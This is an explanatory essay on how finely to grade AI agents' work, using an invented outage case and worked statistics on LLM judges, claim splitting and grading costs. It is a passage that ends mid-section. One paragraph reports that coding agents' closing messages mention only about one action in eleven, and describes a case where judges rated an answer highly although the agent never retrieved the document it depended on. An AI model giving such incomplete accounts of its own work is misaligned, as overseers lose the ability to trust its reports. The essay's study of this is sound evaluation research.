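# Choosing how finely to evaluate the work of AI agents: whole reports or individual decisions

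## Reports, criteria, claims and decisions as things to grade

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as web search or a command line. Companies and researchers now give agents work that used to go to analysts and engineers, such as finding out why a website failed, tracing a break-in on a network, or surveying scientific literature. The agent's final product is usually a written report. The agent also leaves a trace, which is a record of every message it wrote, every tool call it made and every result that came back.

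Whoever judges an agent's work has to decide how large a piece to judge at a time. A grader can give the whole report a single mark, grade it claim by claim, or set it aside and grade the choices the agent made along the way. These methods differ in cost, go wrong in different ways, and can disagree about the same piece of work. The trend is toward smaller pieces. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a move from overall scores, which a model produces in one pass, to judges that plan, use tools and examine each component separately.

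### An invented outage

Suppose an online shop's checkout starts to fail at 14:05. An agent receives the alert and has access to the logs, the release history and a command line. It makes 30 decisions, logged as 120 steps in the trace, and writes a report of 40 claims with a recommended fix. The agent blames version 2.4 of the payment service, which went live at 13:50, and says it used up all the available database connections. It tells the on-call engineer to roll the service back to version 2.3, and gives the command and a check to run afterwards.

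The diagnosis is wrong. A reporting job, recently moved from the night to the afternoon, started at 13:58 and held the connections open. At decision 12 the agent had a list of the two programs using the database, the payment service and the reporting job. It opened the payment service's logs and never looked at the job. It then collected evidence about the release and found some, since the release notes mentioned a larger connection pool. The reporting job happens to finish just as the engineer rolls the service back, so checkout recovers, but it fails again the next afternoon.

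### Six units

| Unit | In the outage case | Question for the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Whole report | The report as handed over | Is this good work? |
| One quality of the report | Its groundedness, for example | How good is the report in this one respect? |
| Rubric criterion | "Gives a way to check that the fix worked" | Does the report meet this requirement? |
| Atomic claim | "Version 2.4 went live at 13:50", one of 40 | Does the evidence support this statement? |
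| Decision | Examining only the payment service, one of 30 | Was this a sound choice, given what the agent knew? |
| Logged step | One query to the log server, one of 120 | Was this action correct and useful? |

A rubric is a list of criteria, often with weights, and a grader usually marks each criterion as met or not met. An atomic claim is a statement small enough to check on its own. The table runs from coarse to fine, but after the fourth row it switches from dividing up the report (into criteria and claims) to dividing up the run (into decisions and steps). One bad decision can affect twenty claims, and a good one, such as dropping an unproductive line of inquiry, may lead to no claim in the report.

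Steps are easy to find because the software around the agent logs one each time the agent acts, but finding a decision takes interpretation. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Centric Research*, restrict the term to recurring commitments that can be posed as a question with a fixed type of answer (yes or no, or one of four options) and a defensible right answer. They add that when a choice is part of generated text, a grader must first identify the alternatives and the criterion for judging between them. At decision 12, the alternatives were to examine the payment service, the reporting job or both. Choices about how to proceed also count as decisions. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *AgentAtlas*, sort these into act, ask, refuse, stop, confirm and recover.

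One decision can cover many steps. An agent that repeats a failing query nine times logs nine steps, but the decision worth grading is the one that led it into the loop. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) places its "key decision step" at that entry point. The evidence for a decision can also be scattered across messages, tool results and intermediate files, as *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out. Some decisions are not logged as steps at all. The outage trace contains every query the agent ran against the payment service, but no line records that the agent never opened the reporting job's log.

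Even when a mistake is in a single step, graders may number that step differently. Mazaheri and Mazaheri asked eight language models to find the critical step in short synthetic traces. The models identified the exact step only 9 to 15% of the time, but came within one step of it 77 to 94% of the time. The researchers suspect that the models and the reference answers followed different conventions. Some models may have counted from one instead of zero, or chosen the tool result that exposed the error when the reference answer was the decision that caused it. If so, the exact-match figure is weak evidence of whether the models found the right place.

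Whether a decision was good is separate from how it turned out. The judge prompt in *DENSE* (2026) leaves out everything that happened after the action, so the judge has only the information the agent had. Under those instructions, a lucky guess counts as a bad decision and a well-founded action that fails for unforeseeable reasons counts as a good one. Decision 12 does badly on this test because the agent already had the list with both programs on it.

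### Groundedness and actionability

Evaluations of investigative work often grade a report's groundedness, which is how far the evidence that the agent had, or that it cites, supports the report's statements. Groundedness is different from truth, and *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) measures the two separately. Judge models check whether the text of the cited or retrieved web pages entails each atomic claim, and another score covers factuality. Supported claims were more factual on average than unsupported ones. Groundedness can also be graded in other units. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) labels each reasoning step in a trace as grounded or not.

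Actionability is how far a report lets its reader take the right next action. The term is established in health communication, where *What Is the PEMAT?*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, calls patient leaflets actionable when readers of varied backgrounds can identify what they can do. It scores this separately from whether they understand the leaflet. For technical reports, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, interviewed 15 practitioners connected with security operations centres, the teams that watch company networks for attacks. The practitioners wanted a clear conclusion (whether the alert is real, how urgent it is, and why), concrete next actions in order of priority, and reasoning they could follow from the evidence to the conclusion.

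The outage report does well on both qualities. Suppose 39 of its 40 claims match the evidence the agent collected, and the other misquotes an error rate. Its groundedness is then 97.5%. A strict grader might also reject the claim that the release caused the outage, since timing and a release note do not prove a cause, but that would only lower the score to 95%.

In *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response*, Drammeh (2025) proposes a formula for scoring how actionable outage advice is. It adds 0.4 times validity (are the actions feasible?), 0.3 times specificity (do they name versions and commands?) and 0.3 times correctness, which depends on how many words the advice shares with a known fix. Advice counts as actionable if it scores above 0.5, so fully feasible and specific advice passes with 0.4 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.7 even if it is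 entirely wrong. Drammeh concedes that the formula captures surface features and can miss whether the advice suits the situation.

Both scores are high, but the engineer still pursues the wrong program. The groundedness score is correct, but it only compares the claims with the evidence the agent gathered, and decision 12 had already limited that evidence to one suspect program.

### What the judge gets to read

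A finer grader would not necessarily have caught the mistake, because how finely a grader judges is a separate choice from what it examines. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, separates what a grader assesses (the output or the process behind it) from how finely (one overall judgment, several scored dimensions, or yes-or-no items), and finds existing methods in all six combinations. Access to the trace is also independent of fineness. One judge can read all 120 steps of the outage run and return a single mark, while another can rule on the 40 claims one at a time without opening the trace. The second judge, however careful, would never come across the reporting job.

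The agent's own account is a poor substitute for the trace. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' closing messages with their action logs in a collection of 5,851 real sessions. The messages mentioned about one action in eleven. Many of the omissions must be harmless, since a summary shouldn't list every file the agent opened, but a judge that sees only the message can't tell which omissions matter. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a case in which two leading language models scored an agent's answer at 0.85 or higher, although the trace showed that the agent had never retrieved the document the answer depended on.

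Some evaluators therefore score what an agent finds separately from what it reports. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) has agents investigate simulated cyberattacks, and measures both the share of the attack's events that the agent finds during the investigation and the share of expected findings that appear in its report. In the same multi-agent design, Claude Opus 4.7 found 71% of the events and Gemini Pro found 64%, but their reports contained 91% and 37% of the expected findings, respectively. A grader who saw only the reports would have judged Gemini Pro a far worse investigator, even though most of the gap arose when the findings were written up.

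One argument against grading the path at all comes from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, which reports that checks for particular steps in a particular order break easily, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. It says that grading what the agent produced is often preferable. This objection is strong against a list of required steps, but weaker against a grader who asks whether a choice was reasonable at the time, or against Flynt's method, which fixes what the agent must check and which evidence is off limits but leaves the route open.

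### Graders, and how to check them

Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of grader. Code is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it rejects valid answers that differ from the expected pattern. A script could confirm that the agent opened the reporting job's log, but only if somebody thought of the job beforehand. Human experts set the standard for the other graders, but they are slow and expensive, and they do not always agree. When two experienced raters applied the checklist of Okada and colleagues to ten real reports, they agreed on somewhat more than 60% of the items. An LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade another system's output, can grade free text at scale, but its verdicts can change from one run to the next and need to be checked against human ones.

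The plainest check is accuracy, the share of the judge's verdicts that match trusted labels. Accuracy flatters a lazy judge when most labels are the same. A judge that marked all 40 claims in the outage report as supported would be right 39 times, or 97.5% of the time, without reading any of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

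For the lazy judge both kinds of agreement are 97.5%, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich supply real counts to work with. They hand-coded 99 claims from coding agents' reports and compared the results with a language model's verdicts:

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: supported | 29 | 7 | 36 |
| Human: unsupported | 37 | 26 | 63 |
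| Total | 66 | 33 | 99 |

The model and the human reader agreed on 29 + 26 = 55 of the 99 claims, or 55.6%. If each had assigned the same totals at random, both would have marked 36/99 × 66/99 = 24.2% of claims "supported" and 63/99 × 33/99 = 21.2% "unsupported", so they would have agreed on 45.5% by chance. Kappa is (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455), or about 0.19. The model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human reader rejected. The sample was stratified by the model's verdicts, so this kappa holds for these 99 claims and not for the whole collection. Still, agreement was poor enough that the two researchers drew no conclusions from the model's rate of unsupported claims.

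Rank correlation compares orderings instead of single verdicts. Suppose experts rank five agents A, B, C, D, E, and the judge ranks them B, A, C, D, E. Spearman's version squares each agent's difference in rank and adds up the squares, which here gives 1 + 1 = 2. With n agents and a sum of S, the correlation is 1 − 6 × S / (n × (n² − 1)), or 0.9 in this example. A judge that gave every agent 20 points too many would still score 1, because the order would not change.

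A judge can also be accurate at one level and inaccurate at another. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) compares an LLM judge's assessments with human labels for single steps, subgoals and whole tasks. If the judge overlooks one completed subgoal and wrongly credits another, its total for the task is still correct.

### What the grade is for

How good a grader has to be, and at which level, depends on how its grades will be used. If the shop is choosing between two agents, or between last month's and this month's version of one agent, it needs a ranking of systems. Marks for single reports then matter only through their average over many outages. Random errors tend to cancel out in that average, but a bias in favour of one system's style does not. A judge with a high rank correlation may work well here even if all its marks are too high.

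The engineer considering the rollback command has to approve or reject a single report in a few minutes, so she cannot rely on an average. She also cannot tell from a groundedness of 97.5% whether the remaining 2.5% affects the recommendation. Sun and colleagues treat this as a problem of attention. They argue that a monitoring model should pick out the few consequential decisions a user ought to verify and attach the evidence for each.

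When checkout fails again the next afternoon, the shop's developers begin a diagnosis. They now know that the report was wrong, so giving it a low mark would add nothing. They need to find where the run went wrong and get some idea of what to change. *Agentic CLEAR* (2026) provides separate evaluations of steps, whole traces and the system across many runs, which developers can use singly or together. Here the search should end at decision 12, and the remedy might be as small as an instruction to list every program that uses a failing resource and examine each one before blaming any of them.

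## What splitting a judgment does to error and cost

To find decision 12, a judge has to rule on all 30 of the agent's decisions instead of giving the report one mark. The judge has 30 chances to be wrong, each ruling costs money, and somebody has to combine the rulings into a grade the shop can use. We can use the outage example to estimate roughly how large these effects are. All the shop's rates, prices and times are assumptions, chosen to be plausible and easy to multiply.

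### One average, many possible reports

If each of a report's 40 claims independently has a 98% chance of being supported, average groundedness is 98%. The chance that all 40 are supported is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, so more than half of the reports contain at least one unsupported claim. For 95% of reports to contain none, the agent would have to support 99.87% of its claims.

The 45% depends on the claims failing independently. An average of 98% means 0.8 unsupported claims per report, but those claims can be distributed across reports in different ways. If no report had more than one unsupported claim, 20% of reports would have none. If the unsupported claims were all in reports where every claim was unsupported, 98% would have none. An agent that builds twenty claims on one bad decision will produce fewer faulty reports than the independent calculation predicts, but each will contain more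 unsupported claims.

### Rules for combining verdicts

Averaging is one rule among several. Assume that decision 12 was the agent's only unsound decision, and that all 18 later decisions relied on it. The same 30 verdicts then give four very different grades:

| Rule | Calculation | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 29 / 30 | 97% |
| Weighted sum, with decision 12 counting ten times as much as any other | 29 / 39 | 74% |
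| No credit for a decision that relies on an unsound one | 11 / 30 | 37% |
| All must pass | One failure | 0% |

The weighted sum works only if someone knows in advance which items deserve more weight. A rubric's author can give extra points for naming the right cause, but is unlikely to foresee decision 12. The third rule requires knowing which decisions depend on which others. Chen and colleagues point out that without this information, a flat weighted sum treats the items as independent and gives credit for items whose prerequisites failed.

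Requiring every decision to pass is the natural rule when any single error is disqualifying, but it needs the most accurate judge. If a judge has an independent 10% chance of wrongly flagging each sound decision, a flawless run of 30 decisions passes only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰).

Real agents' scores also change a lot when the scoring rule changes. *DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on building data pipelines, in which later database tables draw on earlier ones. Its component score tests each table with correct inputs supplied, so an early mistake loses the agent credit for only that table. Its cascading failure score is based on running the agent's own pipeline, and a table gets no credit if anything upstream is wrong. Strict success requires every table to be right.

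When GPT-5 built pipelines from scratch, its component score was 62.0 and its cascading score was 30.8. Inherited errors probably explain much of this gap, since calculation errors inherited from upstream were about three times as common as errors that began in the table itself. They may not explain all of it, because the two scores weight the tables differently. For tasks that modify an existing pipeline, Lei and colleagues loosened the strict definition of success to a cascading score of at least 80, but GPT-5 still succeeded on only 20% of tasks with eight attempts.

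On the tasks that started from scratch, the first two rules, component score and cascading score, ranked all seven models in the same order, so either would have worked for ranking them. For open-ended analysis tasks, the benchmark combines a rubric score with a comparison against baseline reports. Increasing the rubric's share from 50% to 90% also left the order of five agents unchanged, but it raised DeepSeek-V3.1's score from 26.9 to 43.5. With a pass mark of 40, one agent would have passed under the first weighting and four under the second.

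### Why twenty verdicts can be worth three

One argument for splitting a judgment is that random errors cancel when a grader averages many verdicts. How far they cancel depends on whether the errors have a common source. Suppose a judge scores a report on n criteria, each score has an error with variance s², and the errors of any two scores have correlation r. The variance of the sum contains n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of r × s². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

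variance = s² × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

With 20 criteria and independent errors (r = 0), the variance falls to 0.05s². With an assumed correlation of 0.3, it falls only to 0.335s², which is what three independent verdicts would achieve. A rearrangement of the formula explains the difference:

variance = r × s² + (1 − r) × s² / n

Adding criteria shrinks only the second term, so the variance cannot drop below r × s². Going from 20 criteria to 100 lowers the variance from 0.335s² to 0.307s² but requires five times as many verdicts.

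A halo effect raises r. If the judge likes the outage report's tidy layout and confident tone, it may mark up clarity, evidence and usefulness together, and averaging the scores won't remove that shared error. The assumed 0.3 is realistic for some judges. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) found a median correlation of 0.31 between the essay sub-scores that a model gave in one call, after allowing for the essays' quality, and 0.16 when each sub-score had its own call. At 0.16, twenty criteria would reduce the variance to 0.202s², well below the variance with a hundred criteria at 0.3.

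The formula assumes that narrow and broad questions are equally hard to judge, but a narrow one may be easier, or harder if the judge has lost the context. The formula also covers only random error, not constant bias.

Experiments on people are consistent with diminishing returns from splitting a judgment. In *Effects of decomposition level on the intrarater reliability of multiattribute alternative evaluation* (1992), people rated six hypothetical jobs twice, two weeks apart, using anything from one overall score to twelve attribute scores. The more attributes they used, the closer their second scores came to their first, though each further split helped less. The correlation between the two sessions did not improve significantly, so finer rating may have steadied the scores without making the order of preference more consistent. *Random Error in Holistic Evaluations and Additive Decompositions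 of Multi-attribute Utility* also found less random error in ratings built up from attributes than in overall ratings, with both three and five attributes.

The same formula limits the benefit of adding judges. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones. For language models, that number can be very small. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The benchmark had 100 human labels for each of its 1,000 sentence pairs. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Its majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time,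 compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% in a simulation with independent errors. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the same pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

Even a different type of model may not give an independent judgment. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared LLM judges with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. On the errors Jev was most confident about, 96.0% of the LLM judges' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. "Error" here means disagreement with human raters, so unstated rating conventions or noisy labels may explain part of the overlap. Still, approval of the outage report by several judges is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent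 approvals would be.

### Most flags are false when errors are rare

A judge that works decision by decision faces a further difficulty, because most of what it reads is sound. Assume that 5% of the agent's decisions are unsound, that the judge catches 80% of these, and that it clears 90% of the sound ones. Per report of 30 decisions, the averages are:

| | Judge flags | Judge clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
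| Unsound | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Sound | 2.85 | 25.65 | 28.5 |
| Total | 4.05 | 25.95 | 30 |

The judge flags 4.05 decisions per report on average, and only 1.2 of those flags, or 30%, are right. The flags also become less reliable as the agent gets better. With the same judge, 67% of flags would be right for an agent that errs in 20% of its decisions, but only 7% would be right for an agent that errs in 1%.

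Most of the flags are false alarms, but they still help developers choose which decisions to read. When checkout fails for the second time and the developers know that the run contains at least one bad decision, they can read roughly four flagged decisions instead of all 30, with an 80% chance that decision 12 is among them.

### Measuring an agent with an unreliable judge

The same judge can do better at estimating how often the agent errs overall. The raw flag rate is 4.05 / 30, or 13.5%, far above the true 5%. But the judge's errors inflate it in a predictable way. If e is the unknown share of unsound decisions, flags come from 80% of that share and from 10% of the rest:

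flag rate = 0.8 × e + 0.1 × (1 − e) = 0.1 + 0.7 × e

Solving for e gives (0.135 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 0.05, the true rate. In general:

e = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. The correction doesn't show which flags are right. It works because false alarms, though individually unpredictable, make up a steady share of a large total. If the shop produces 200 reports a week, the judge rules on 6,000 decisions, and the 5% estimate is accurate to within about 1.2 percentage points (a 95% interval). This assumes that the decisions are independent and that the shop knows the judge's two rates exactly.

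Measuring those rates takes many human labels. Suppose engineers label 1,000 randomly chosen decisions and the shop uses the labels to measure the judge. By the variance formula of Lee and colleagues, the margin of error grows to about 3 percentage points either way. If the engineers had ignored the judge and counted the unsound decisions among their 1,000, the margin would have been 1.4 points. The judge makes the estimate worse because 95% of decisions are sound, so a small mistake in the false-alarm rate produces an error that is large relative to the few unsound decisions. If that rate were 11% and the shop believed it was 10%, this alone would put the estimate off by 1.4 points.

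Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which a corrected judge beats the same number of human labels used directly. They evaluated seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between two chatbots' answers, and none met these conditions. GPT-4.1-mini did meet them on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

The labels are worth collecting only if the shop keeps using them. It then needs no new labels in later weeks, and a week-to-week change in the error rate is easier to measure than the error rate itself, because a mistake in the estimated false-alarm rate largely cancels out. If the flag rate rose from 13.5% to 17%, the implied error rate would double from 5% to 10%, far more than sampling noise would explain. The correction still works if the share of sound decisions changes, as long as the judge's two rates stay the same.

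That condition can fail when the agent changes. Suppose a new version makes exactly as many mistakes but explains itself in a style that raises the judge's false-alarm rate from 10% to 14%. The flag rate rises to 17.3%, and the old correction then gives an estimated error rate of 10.4%, about twice the true rate.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions. The raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33.0 points behind. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its catch rate minus its false-alarm rate was 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. The correction divides by that difference, so a weak judge magnifies any mismatch between the shared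 error rates and a model's actual ones. Another method, which starts from human labels for each model's own answers and uses the judge only to adjust them, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points. Anyone comparing two agents should therefore label some decisions from both.

When systems differ widely in quality, judges can rank them correctly even if many of their single verdicts are wrong. Lei and colleagues had experts mark more than 7,000 rubric items in 300 responses from eight models, then had eight LLM judges mark the same items. The judges' agreement with the experts on individual items ranged from 0.68 to 0.83 on weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement. Yet every judge ranked the eight models in the same order as the experts.

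### The bill

If one ruling costs 2 cents, judging 6,000 decisions a week costs $120. The judge also produces 810 flags. If an engineer needs five minutes to check each one, checking takes 67.5 hours a week, which is more than one full-time job, and 47.5 of those hours are spent on the 570 false alarms. At an assumed $100 an hour, checking costs $6,750, so making the judge free would reduce the total cost by less than 2%.

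Two cents per verdict may be too high an estimate for short texts. Rao and Callison-Burch obtained 5,003 verdicts on rubric criteria for 6.3 cents with Jev. The LLM judges cost 29 to 325 times as much, but still less than half a cent per verdict. A judge that must read a long trace before each verdict will cost more. Either way, the shop gains more from fewer false alarms than from cheaper verdicts. If the judge cleared 95% of sound decisions instead of 90%, the shop would spend almost 24 fewer hours a week on checking.

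The shop could send every flag to a second judge and keep only those that both judges raise. If the second judge had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, the 570 weekly false alarms would fall to 57, but the extra check would cost $16 and discard some correct flags. If the second judge repeated four out of five of the first's false alarms, 456 would remain. LLM judges' errors overlap closely, so the shop should measure the overlap between its two judges before counting on the reduction.

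Finer grading pays when

extra errors caught × value of catching one > extra judging cost + extra checking cost

where "extra" means compared with the coarser grade that the shop would otherwise use. Assume that a single mark for the report would have caught none of the 240 unsound decisions that the judge catches each week. Judging and checking cost $6,870, so each catch has to be worth at least $29. Preventing a second checkout failure is surely worth more than that, but many unsound decisions do no harm, and a catch that nobody acts on is worth nothing. The threshold rises as the agent improves: with 1% of decisions unsound, each catch would have to be worth $114. If the shop wants only the weekly error rate, nobody has to open the flags, and the running cost falls to $120 plus whatever labelling keeps the judge's error rates up to date.

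## Groundedness checked claim by claim or as a whole

The outage report's groundedness score of 97.5% was the share of its atomic claims that the evidence supported. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced this way of grading long answers from language models. The researchers asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers to check the claims against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's biographies averaged about 35 claims each, and Wikipedia supported 58% of them. Sentences would have been too large a unit, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. The human checks cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers built an automated version, whose estimates came within 2 percentage points of the human scores.

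Min and colleagues point out that their score measures only precision, the share of an answer's claims that are supported, and not recall, the share of what the answer should contain that it includes. A system can therefore raise its score by writing less.

SAFE, a method from 2024 that checks each claim with Google searches, comes with a score that penalises short answers. As *HalluLens* (2025) explains, this score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with recall based on the answer length that people prefer. If K is the number of supported claims a reader would want, then:

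recall = supported claims / K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With K set at 64, the outage report has a precision of 0.975, a recall of 39/64 = 0.61 and an F1@64 of 0.75. The choice of K greatly affects the score. GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 out of 100 with K at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178. This kind of recall also counts claims regardless of whether a reader needs them. If the agent added 25 true statements about the payment service's release, the outage report's score would rise from 0.75 to 0.99, even though the report still wouldn't mention the reporting job.

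### Splitting the answer or the reference

Splitting takes extra work, and it does not always lead to a better verdict. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave judge models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had them call the candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported. A candidate that was correct but left out part of the reference counted as partially supported. The judges reached each verdict in a single call, using one of four designs:

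- **Answer-splitting:** list the claims in the candidate and check each against the reference.
- **Reference-splitting:** list the claims in the reference and check whether the candidate covers each.
- **Two-way splitting:** do both.
- **Holistic:** assess correctness, completeness and unsupported detail without splitting anything.

Zhang took 200 questions from each of three datasets and made two test rows per question, so each dataset had 400 rows. In one row, the candidate was an exact copy of the reference, so the right verdict was "supported". The candidate in the other row depended on the dataset. For TruthfulQA, which collects questions that people often get wrong, it was an incorrect answer, typically a common misconception, so the right verdict was "unsupported". ASQA has ambiguous questions with several correct answers, and QAMPARI has questions whose answers are lists. For both,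 the candidate contained only the first half of the answers, so the right verdict was "partially supported".

Three models judged with all four designs. Their accuracy on ASQA was:

| Design | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite | Tokens per call (GPT-4.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-splitting | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% | 475 |
| Holistic | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% | 410 |
| Two-way splitting | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% | 701 |
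| Reference-splitting | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% | 526 |

A fourth model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, used only the answer-splitting and holistic designs. Across all four models, the holistic design was 7.25 to 15.5 points more accurate than answer-splitting and used fewer tokens. Reference-splitting was 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate than the holistic design and used 28 to 29% more tokens. Half of the answers were exact copies of the reference, so a judge that approved everything would have scored 50%. GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite scored little better than 50% with answer-splitting, and recognised only 16% and 12.5% of the incomplete answers as incomplete, respectively.

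One ASQA question asks when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The reference answer gives two dates, 28 July 1923 for the bridge and 26 October 1928 for its arch, but the candidate answer gives only the first. When Opus 4.6 split the candidate answer into claims, it called the answer "supported", because its single claim matched the reference. This method can't detect omissions, since it checks only the claims an answer makes. Splitting the reference instead gives two claims, of which the candidate covers one, so the verdict was "partially supported". The holistic judge also noticed the missing arch date.

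Telling the judge to consider completeness did not solve the problem. On a sample of 50 ASQA rows, Opus 4.6 scored 78% with answer-splitting whether or not the instructions mentioned completeness, while three versions of the holistic instructions scored 88 to 94%. The form the judge fills in may matter more. The answer-splitting form had lists of supported and unsupported claims, whereas the holistic form had a field for unsupported or missing points. When Zhang combined the holistic instructions with the claim lists, accuracy fell from 88% to 80% for Opus 4.6 and from 72% to 62% for GPT-4.1, close to the answer-splitting results. Each row is worth two points in a sample this small, but adding a field for omissions would be easy to try.

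On QAMPARI, the holistic design again beat answer-splitting, by 1.75 to 7 points. Half a list is easy to recognise, and the holistic and reference-splitting designs both scored above 99%. Reference-splitting therefore used 63 to 69% more tokens than the holistic design for almost no improvement.

On TruthfulQA, answer-splitting was at least as accurate as the holistic design for every model, with leads of 0.5 to 3.25 points. Only the leads for Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet 4.6 were statistically significant, and each came from 12 questions. One question asks which side of the road you have to drive on. The reference answer is that it depends on the country, but the candidate answer is that you have to drive on the right. Opus 4.6 called this "unsupported" when it split the answer, but "partially supported" when it judged the answer holistically. Here the answer states the mistake outright,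 so the mistake appears in the list of claims.

The outage report doesn't mention the reporting job, an omission like the missing arch date. A judge that split the evidence instead of the report could start from the agent's list of the two programs using the database and find that the report accounts for only one. The judge would need a short list like this to work from, because 120 steps of evidence contain many facts that a good report leaves out.

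### Correct or complete

Reference-splitting had an advantage on ASQA because of how Zhang built the labels. A "partially supported" candidate was one that lacked half of the reference's answers, and reference-splitting checks for almost exactly that.

The order reversed under a looser standard. Zhang labelled 60 rows from the three datasets and disagreed with the constructed labels on nine, all from ASQA. In one of these, the candidate correctly answers that the states ratified the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution on 6 December 1865. The constructed label was "partially supported", because the reference also covers the amendment's earlier passage by Congress. Zhang considered the answer supported, as most readers probably would.

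With the constructed labels, Opus 4.6 was right on 59 of the 60 rows when it split the reference, 55 when it judged holistically and 53 when it split the answer. With Zhang's own labels, the order reversed: it was right on 54 rows when it split the answer, 52 when it judged holistically and 50 when it split the reference. The other two models' results reversed in the same way. The ranking therefore depends on whether "supported" means correct or complete. The test does not establish that answer-splitting is better, because it led the holistic design by only one or two rows under Zhang's labels, and those labels came from one person who may have seen the judges' verdicts.

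An over-detailed reference could also lead a judge to reject good reports. When Zhang had two Claude models write 100 new answers to ASQA questions, judges that split the reference accepted only 19 to 36% of them as fully supported. Some of the answers were incomplete, so it is unclear how many rejections were mistakes.

### What claims lose when a model splits them

Language models usually extract claims faithfully. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one misstated the original answer, but another 13 made no sense without the surrounding text.

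A claim that makes sense on its own can also lack a qualification it needs. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a statement that France had 64.5 million people in 2026, excluding its overseas departments. Splitting it finely produces the claim that France has 64.5 million people, which a judge may reject if its source includes the overseas departments. If the statement stays whole, a wrong year makes all of it false. The paper's method keeps the population figure as the main fact and scores the year and the exclusion as separate qualifiers, so a statement with the wrong year loses one point out of three.

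On 157 ChatGPT biographies, the resulting scores correlated with human scores at 0.89 to 0.91, depending on the model used. Two earlier methods, one with finer claims and one with coarser ones, reached 0.86 to 0.90. How the claims were split therefore made little difference to a biography's overall score. The qualifiers are more useful for showing an editor which part of a claim is wrong.

Splitting can also add claims that are not worth checking. Zheng and Lee (2025), in *Reasoning-CV*, had GPT-4o split the claim that Cristiano Ronaldo and his team lost all their international matches. One of the two resulting claims was that Ronaldo has a team. If the grade is the share of supported claims, this trivial claim raises the false sentence's grade from 0% to 50%.

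Splitting a claim and requiring every part to pass can also make verdicts worse. When Zheng and Lee ran the same fact-checking model on whole claims and on split ones, its average score across five tests was 73.3 for whole claims and 65.7 for split ones. Splitting lowered the score by 4.2 points for claims that combined two linked facts, 10.0 for three and 13.9 for four. The parts of such claims refer to one another, so splitting probably removes connections that the model needs.

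Stronger models may avoid these losses without gaining anything. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that GPT-4 performed almost the same when it checked two to four atomic facts in place of each claim, although the cost was two to four times as high. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting claims about numbers into sub-questions made verdicts worse, mainly because some sub-questions led the model to reason about side issues.

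### Matching the evidence to the claim

*CREDENCE* (2026) argues for splitting compound sentences because it is hard to retrieve evidence for them directly. Splitting helps with this only if each part then gets its own evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested how much separate evidence matters. They collected 399 complex rumours from Twitter and split them into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators marked each sub-claim as true, false or unverified, and highlighted the sentences in news articles that justified the verdict. A language model, Qwen3-14B, then judged whether each whole rumour was true or false.

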